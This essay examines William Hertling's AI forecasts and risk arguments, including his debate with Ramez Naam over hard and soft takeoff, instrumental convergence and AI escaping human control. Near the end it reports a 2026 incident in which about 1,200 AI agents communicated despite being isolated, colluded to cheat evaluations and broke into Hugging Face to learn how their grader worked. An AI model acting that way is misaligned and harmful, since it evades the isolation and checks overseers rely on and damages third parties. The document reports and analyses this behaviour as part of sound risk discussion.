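Hertling also admitted that the method couldn't have predicted Wikipedia, because nobody could have guessed from connection speeds that volunteers would write an encyclopedia. Napster suits the method better, since sharing music was an obvious thing to try once people had enough bandwidth. But if strong AI needed an idea as unexpected as Wikipedia, the hardware could exist for decades before anyone thought of it, so his concession is bigger than he made it sound. In his reply to the novelist Ramez Naam, he accepted that AI might still lack its equivalent of the aircraft engine.

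The top left cell of Hertling's table already gave reason to doubt his forecast. In 2012 large companies had 10,000 computers, enough for the easy simulation, but no strong AI had appeared. Hertling concluded that the brain must be harder to simulate than the easy estimate assumed, but the result could equally have meant that hardware was not enough. If every missed date counts only against the brain estimate, the theory that hardware leads to AI can't be refuted until every date in the table has passed.

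AI's progress since then supports his forecast more than these objections suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On its largely software tasks, this length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Hertling's definition of strong AI also requires self-motivation, which these tests don't measure, but his range looks far better than the view he encountered at a science fiction panel around 2012, where most people thought strong AI was fifty years away.

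The row of his table for 10,000 computers, which runs from 2012 to 2028, fits best. Faster processors can't be the whole explanation, though. At 47% a year, a computer's speed doubles about every 22 months, while METR found that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests AI companies gained a lot from using more machines and better methods, and Hertling had deliberately left methods out. The models also learn from huge amounts of data rather than simulating a brain neuron by neuron, so his brain estimates may have been the wrong threshold even where his dates were close.

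### Hobbyists and closet-sized data centres

Hertling worried most about the lower rows of the table. By 2040, a dedicated person could assemble the 100 computers needed for even the difficult simulation, and he thought thousands of hobbyists would then advance AI much faster than a few research labs. He pointed to the Netflix Prize, a contest in which outsiders outperformed Netflix's own film recommendation software. Hobbyists had also cut the price of a drone autopilot from $20,000 to $500.

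This hasn't happened. In 2026 a few large companies build the most capable models. Anyone can download and adapt some good ones, but companies trained most of those too. In Hertling's own table, an organisation with 10,000 computers reaches every threshold 24 years before a person with one, which explains why labs would lead. The Netflix Prize is also a poor comparison, because Netflix gave contestants the data and a precise way to score their answers, and they could work with ordinary computers.

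He made a similar mistake about data centres. His computers had shrunk 290-fold between an Apple //e in 1986 and a Motorola phone in 2012. This suggested that by the early 2030s a computer would be smaller than a stick of chewing gum and about 2,000 times as powerful. He calculated that his living room would hold 100,000 of them, equal to two million computers of 2014, or roughly all of Google's. His figures actually give 200 million. He predicted that people would keep their data and applications in their pockets to avoid network delays, and that closet-sized data centres would make the giant ones "totally obsolete" within twenty years.

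That deadline is still about eight years away, but companies are building bigger data centres than ever. Hertling had asked how much space Google's 2014 workload would need in the 2030s, but what Google would do with the extra power mattered more. He expected an AI program that needed 10,000 computers to need 100 ten years later and only one after twenty. A given program does need fewer computers each year, but a company that still has 10,000 can use them to build something better.

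The shrinking trend was also his weakest. He tested it on a small Toshiba laptop from 1996 and found that his phone should have been about one cubic inch, but it was six. Phones have stayed near that size since, because people want a screen they can read. He used the trend to predict that by 2030 a computer would fit in a quarter-inch cube, small enough to implant in the brain. But the 0.12 cubic inches he gives for that year would fill a cube nearly half an inch wide, and his trend doesn't reach a quarter-inch cube until about 2039.

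### The talks

Hertling mostly presented these ideas to people who worked in technology. His exchange with Wilson was on 13 March 2012 at SXSW Interactive, the technology festival in Austin, Texas. Hertling (2012) announced the panel as "Wall-E or Terminator: Predicting the Future of AI", with Chris Robson, chief scientist at the data firm Parametric Marketing, as the third speaker. Hertling told the audience that a cat has about a tenth of a human's brainpower, so a robotic cat wandering down the street would mean that human-level AI was about ten years away. At his own growth rate, it would be six years. The newspaper's reporter advised some skepticism toward both novelists. In May, Hertling posted *Podcast from The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), in which Kim joined the three speakers.

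He returned to the festival for a session in 2013. SXSW's *A.I. Apocalypse* says that he would read from the novel and then discuss trends in real AI.

On 14 March 2014 Hertling spoke at the University of Colorado's law school, at a Silicon Flatirons centre conference on what entrepreneurs could learn from science fiction. Silicon Flatirons' *The Fiction to Reality Timeline* lists an opening conversation between Hertling and Feld, then a panel with both of them, a marketing executive and an English instructor. Hertling recalled that he and Feld discussed the inspiration for *Avogadro Corp*, their influences and investing. Brad Bernthal, the law professor who moderated the panel and was then halfway through the novel, told Xconomy that people who knew AI respected Hertling's thoughts on the singularity (*What Entrepreneurs Can Learn from Sci-Fi*, 2014).

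Later that year he spoke at Defrag, also in Colorado, which the Kurzweil Library's *Defrag 2014* (2014) describes as a small conference for technologists and senior executives. In his slides he forecast human-level AI between 2025 and 2050, almost the same range as the 2024 to 2050 in his guest post. In June 2015 he gave a talk in the Netherlands that began with the forecasting method and then covered the next thirty years. The reading list he posted afterwards, *future of technology resources* (2015), includes warehouse robots, self-driving cars, neural implants and Crystal, a plugin that analysed and improved people's emails, much as ELOPe was supposed to do before David changed it.

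Hertling spoke to a broader audience at the Conference on World Affairs in Boulder, which is free and open to the public. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Conference on World Affairs brings top speakers on AI, autonomy* (2019) lists him on a panel called "Past the Turing Test: The Future of AI" on 12 April 2019. On his consulting page, he also mentions a talk on the future of technology and AI to a national assembly of chief information and technology officers, without saying when or where he gave it.

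## His Arguments About the Risks of AI

Hertling wrote most of his essays on the dangers of AI between 2012 and 2015, while he was writing the Singularity novels. The essays are less dramatic than the novels. He thought AI could do great harm without armed robots or an AI that became superintelligent overnight, neither of which he expected.

### Too little intelligence

In a blog post from late 2012, Hertling argued that many of AI's dangers come from too little intelligence rather than too much. He wrote that stock-trading programs could cause a worldwide economic collapse without understanding what they had done, and that military drones would soon kill people on orders, without any judgement of their own. He also used an analogy from his friend Chris Robson, who had been on the SXSW panel with him: someone who meets a thuggish-looking stranger late at night doesn't hope the stranger is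 stupid, because a more intelligent stranger is less likely to be a threat.

The examples are better than the analogy. An intelligent stranger may be safer because he shares most people's feelings about violence and knows he could go to prison. An AI might have neither of these reasons to hold back, and more intelligence would then only make it better at whatever it was doing. Even a trading program that could foresee a crash would try to avoid it only if that were one of its goals.

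Hertling also gave the opposite case, from Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One*. Collins argues that striking first is a winning strategy, so any AI clever enough to realise that people could switch it off will see them as a threat and eliminate them. Both could be right, since Hertling meant the earliest problems with AI and Collins meant a later stage, when an AI can plan against people. But Collins's AI also has to expect to win, a calculation Hertling later gave to XOR in *The Turing Exception*.

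### Naam's case against a singularity

In early 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts for the blog of Charlie Stross, another science fiction writer, arguing that the singularity was a long way off. Hertling, who admired Naam's books, replied that it was closer than Naam thought. The two had already met. In November 2013, the podcaster Nikola Danaylov had interviewed both of them in Seattle, at the home of the novelist Greg Bear.

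They were arguing about two different kinds of singularity. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself far beyond human ability within minutes, days or weeks. In a soft takeoff, people build a human-level AI that improves and spreads over years or decades.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, Naam argues against a hard takeoff on the grounds that each gain in intelligence is probably harder to achieve than the last. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, so that doubling the intelligence makes the design four times as hard. A human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI can do twice as much design work as the team, but its successor is only √2 times as intelligent as itself. The gains keep shrinking, and the sequence 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on approaches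 4, so no later AI is ever twice as intelligent as the first. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, each AI could build one twice as intelligent as itself, and intelligence would grow without limit.

In Naam's original post, which the essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This is hard to defend, because an AI twice as capable as its makers would then do a worse job than they did. The updated figure fixes the problem and still leads to the conclusion Naam wanted.

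Gwern's main objection to the calculation is that it assumes a fixed amount of computing power, when a capable AI could get more. If each generation had twice the computing power of the last, and twice the power did twice the work, intelligence would end up doubling every generation even under Naam's square law. Naam acknowledged in the second post that the model left out new hardware added over time.

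Naam also pointed to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then uses those to design the next ones. This has gone on for decades, but the time it takes for chips to double in power has stayed roughly constant. It's a useful example of self-improvement without an explosion. However, better chips improve only the tools that Intel's engineers use, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would also improve the engineer.

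The philosopher David Thorstad later made a similar case against rapid self-improvement. One of his reasons, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, is that innovations tend to get harder to find once people have made the easy ones.

### A thousand ideas at twelve hours each

Hertling agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff was unlikely. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) added that testing takes too long. He imagined a first AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment to see whether it helps, and an hour of tests to check that nothing else has got worse. Trying the ideas one after another would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, for one round of improvements.

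If the AI could run 100 tests at once, the round would take five days, so the argument depends on Hertling's premise that the first AI will be too large to copy. If each test needs 10,000 computers, 100 simultaneous tests need a million. That is half the number he thought Google had in 2014, so by his own figures one very determined company could have run them all at once.

The premise also gets weaker with time. Hertling expected the same AI to need only 100 computers after ten years, so the original 10,000 could then run 100 copies. His argument therefore rules out a hard takeoff only for the first few years after the first AI, unless the computing power that later AIs need grows as fast as hardware improves.

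Even five-day rounds wouldn't guarantee a hard takeoff, because each round also has to produce a large enough gain. Here Naam's argument gives a stronger reason to doubt a hard takeoff than Hertling's does. Under the square law with fixed computing power, the first AI's intelligence would at most double, even if testing were instant. If Naam is wrong about the difficulty, slow testing might be the only thing preventing an explosion.

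AI companies in 2026 can easily copy their models. Training a model takes an enormous amount of computing, but running a copy takes far less. Hertling doesn't make this distinction in his example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. A growing number of its researchers were running four or more agents at the same time.

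The agents also do a substantial share of the research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their ability was uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

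The other half of Hertling's argument, that testing takes time and machines, has held up better. An agent that suggests a new training method may be easy to copy, but testing the method still takes computing power. In September, OpenAI called computing power a limit on progress that might matter more as other bottlenecks eased. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. But the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, partly because OpenAI had more computing power than the year before.

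In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) remains sceptical that many agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. A post from the previous month made the same case against a fast takeoff through self-improvement. So far, AI has improved over years rather than weeks, as both writers expected.

### Why a soft takeoff could still escape control

Naam thought the first AI smarter than any human would be less capable than the tens of thousands of people who had built it and its hardware combined, so it wouldn't take over the world. Hertling agreed about the first AI but thought people would soon lose this advantage, because they could copy the AI but not its builders.

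He used chess as an example. Since 2005, a program on an ordinary computer had been able to beat the strongest human players. Hertling guessed that there were at most a few thousand very strong players, but millions of computers could run the best program. Similarly, as hardware improved, a single AI that needed 10,000 computers could become a whole population within twenty years. Or it could run 10,000 times faster and gain 10,000 times the experience of a human. He thought the AIs' numbers, speed and different motivations would together create a future that was probably out of human control.

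The chess example supports the first two parts of this but not the third, because millions of chess programs haven't taken control of anything. A chess program does nothing except play chess when somebody starts it. Hertling needed a reason to think that AIs would have goals of their own that would conflict with people's.

Early in 2014, Hertling was reading *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about the dangers of AI, and found in it a general argument for an idea he was already using in his fiction. Barrat argues that even an AI whose only goal is to win at chess will try to control its own resources, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Hertling noted that all his novels had similar themes. ELOPe, the AI in his 2011 novel, protects its servers for this reason, and that novel came out two years before Barrat's book.

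It also made him look differently at his day job. His team was building a web service that ran sequences of other web services. They wanted to automate testing, deployment and scaling, which meant adding computers as demand grew. Then they realised that their software was designed to do this kind of job, so it could test and deploy itself and add its own computers. Hertling thought this was very similar to what Barrat was describing. The service had no goals and would have added computers only because programmers told it to, but the story shows that sensible engineers can give a program control of its own resources just to save themselves work.

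Naam doubted that anyone would build an AI with a will of its own. He argued that nobody knew how to, and that a car would be worse if it had opinions or asked for a raise. A sentient AI would also pose ethical problems that investors would rather avoid, such as whether switching it off was murder. Hertling replied that ethical problems hadn't stopped people from building nuclear bombs, and that customers did want initiative. They would expect a self-driving car to find a faster route or avoid a dangerous neighbourhood. When he asked a conference audience who would like to be friends with Data, the android from *Star Trek*, more than half raised their hands.

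Naam was discussing feelings and Hertling mostly initiative, so they were partly addressing different questions. Naam expected people to want an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions, and thought it could do so without being sentient. OpenAI's coding agents, which can work towards a goal for hours, are close to this, and the company didn't have to settle whether they feel anything before putting them to use. Hertling was right that people would want AI with initiative, which is what matters for Barrat's argument.

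Hertling also overstated how far Naam agreed with him. He wrote that even Naam thought it would be feasible to upload a human brain by around 2040. Naam had predicted only that a supercomputer fast enough to simulate one would be on sale by 2035 to 2040. Naam also warned that existing simulations left out parts of the brain that might matter, such as the glial cells, and that early uploads would probably not work quite right.

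### Five sources of harm

In late 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and compared it to summoning a demon. Many people ridiculed him. Hertling interrupted work on a novel to defend him and listed five ways AI could do harm.

| Source of harm | Hertling's example | Who intends the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A programming bug shuts down the power grid | Nobody |
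| Unintended side effects | A mining robot harvests the foundations of buildings | Nobody |
| Complex interactions | Trading programs nearly bring down the financial markets | Nobody |
| Intentional decisions | An AI decides that humans are a threat, or is angry or vengeful | The AI |
| Human terrorism | A person uses nanotechnology developed with AI to attack others | A person |

Hertling said that accidents and complex interactions had already happened, and that neither required human-level AI. This fits his earlier view that too little intelligence was the more immediate danger. He expected new risks once AI reached human level.

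Hertling thought AI differed from older technologies in its speed and scale. A financial collapse could be over in seconds, before anyone noticed. A bad doctor might harm a few dozen patients, but a bad medical AI in every hospital could harm hundreds of thousands. The hospital example is a strong one. The harm is so large because every hospital uses the same program, so hospitals could limit it by introducing the program gradually or using several different ones, a remedy Hertling didn't mention. His other comparisons assume more. He wrote that a human can trip one circuit breaker while an AI could trip all the world's circuit breakers, but that assumes the AI can get access to them.

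An attack in July 2026 provides a test of the list. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 of the agents had earlier found a way to communicate when they should have been isolated from one another. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' view that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the program scoring their test worked.

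The break-in involved many agents, so it fits Hertling's category of complex interactions fairly well, but it fits his other categories less well. The mining robot does damage because it takes no account of the people in the building, while the agents attacked Hugging Face on purpose. They weren't angry, and there is no sign that they saw humans as a threat. They did something harmful because it helped with a goal that had nothing to do with harm. ELOPe does the same in *Avogadro Corp*, and Barrat's argument predicts it, so it's surprising that Hertling left it off his list. The break-in also fits poorly with his claim about too little intelligence, since less capable agents couldn't have carried it out.

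### What the sceptics were denying

After Defrag, the Colorado conference where he spoke that year, Hertling complained that when he questioned people who said AI posed no risk, they were usually denying only that a superintelligence made from existing technology would wipe out humanity with robots, as Skynet tries to do in the *Terminator* films. He thought this was the wrong thing to argue about, and he criticized each part of the claim.

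Hertling began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many terrible events fall short of that, including the Second World War, which by Hertling's figure killed about 4% of the world's population. He argued that an AI wouldn't need robots to hurt people, because it could control the information they saw, blackmail them or kill particular opponents. It also wouldn't need to be superintelligent to act far faster and more widely than any human.

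He thought unintentional harm was more likely than any of these. If home heating failed across a region in winter, many people could freeze. If all transport stopped, cities would run out of food in about three days. If computers stopped the pumping stations, cities would run out of water. He noted that Google's self-driving car had no manual controls, so people couldn't take over if its software failed.

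Some people saw no point in discussing the risks before strong AI existed. Hertling replied that nobody should wait to build asteroid defences until an asteroid is on its way. The comparison is a little unfair, because astronomers know what an asteroid is like, while nobody in 2014 knew how strong AI would work. But it suits his own examples well, since a city can give its water pumps manual controls without knowing anything about the AI that might one day run them.

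However, Hertling went too far when he wrote that a superintelligence killing all of humanity hardly seemed worth discussing next to the more likely risks. An unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it is bad enough, and he used this reasoning himself when he brought up asteroids. OpenAI now treats self-improving AI as a practical problem, and in September 2026 it said that it didn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

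### What Hertling wanted done

Hertling wanted AI development to continue and hoped it would bring shorter working hours, better medicine and a healthier planet. But he thought almost all the research effort was going into creating AI and very little into making it safe. He welcomed Musk's warnings because they might help correct this, though he didn't say how much money safety should get.

Hertling's main complaint about Naam's posts was that telling people the singularity was far off would discourage them from preparing for it. He admitted that Naam might be right and that it could be a hundred years away. He compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on several unknown probabilities. His argument is a good reason to put some resources into safety even if Naam was probably right about the timing.

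Hertling's plan assumes that safety work can keep up if it gets enough money. OpenAI said in 2026 that it couldn't count on this, and after the Hugging Face break-in it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Better-funded safety research might have made the pause unnecessary, but it might also have found more reasons to stop.

Hertling discussed other precautions with Danaylov on the podcast *Singularity 1on1*. Danaylov's summary of the first interview (2014) lists hard and soft takeoffs, whether an AI apocalypse was plausible, and whether the singularity was more likely to start in a hacker's garage or a military lab. The summary of the second (2015) lists a kill switch for the internet, wider access to the hardware needed for AI, the importance of ethics, and whether AI or humanity was the greater danger. The summaries don't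 include Hertling's answers.

His other work shows how difficult a kill switch would be. Turning off the internet might stop an AI from spreading, but it could also stop the transport and water systems he worried about losing. A shutdown wouldn't have stopped Adam in *The Last Firewall*, who had already cut himself off from the network. As hardware became cheaper, more people could restart the same AI afterwards.

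Hertling also wrote a nine-question online survey to learn what the public thought about the risks and benefits of AI and how it might develop. He asked readers to share it on Twitter and Facebook, but his invitation includes no results. Even with many responses, the survey would mostly have reached people who already followed him or his readers, so the results would have been weak evidence of what the broader public thought. The survey, the essays and both interviews came years before ChatGPT, and they aren't evidence of what Hertling thinks of today's language models.
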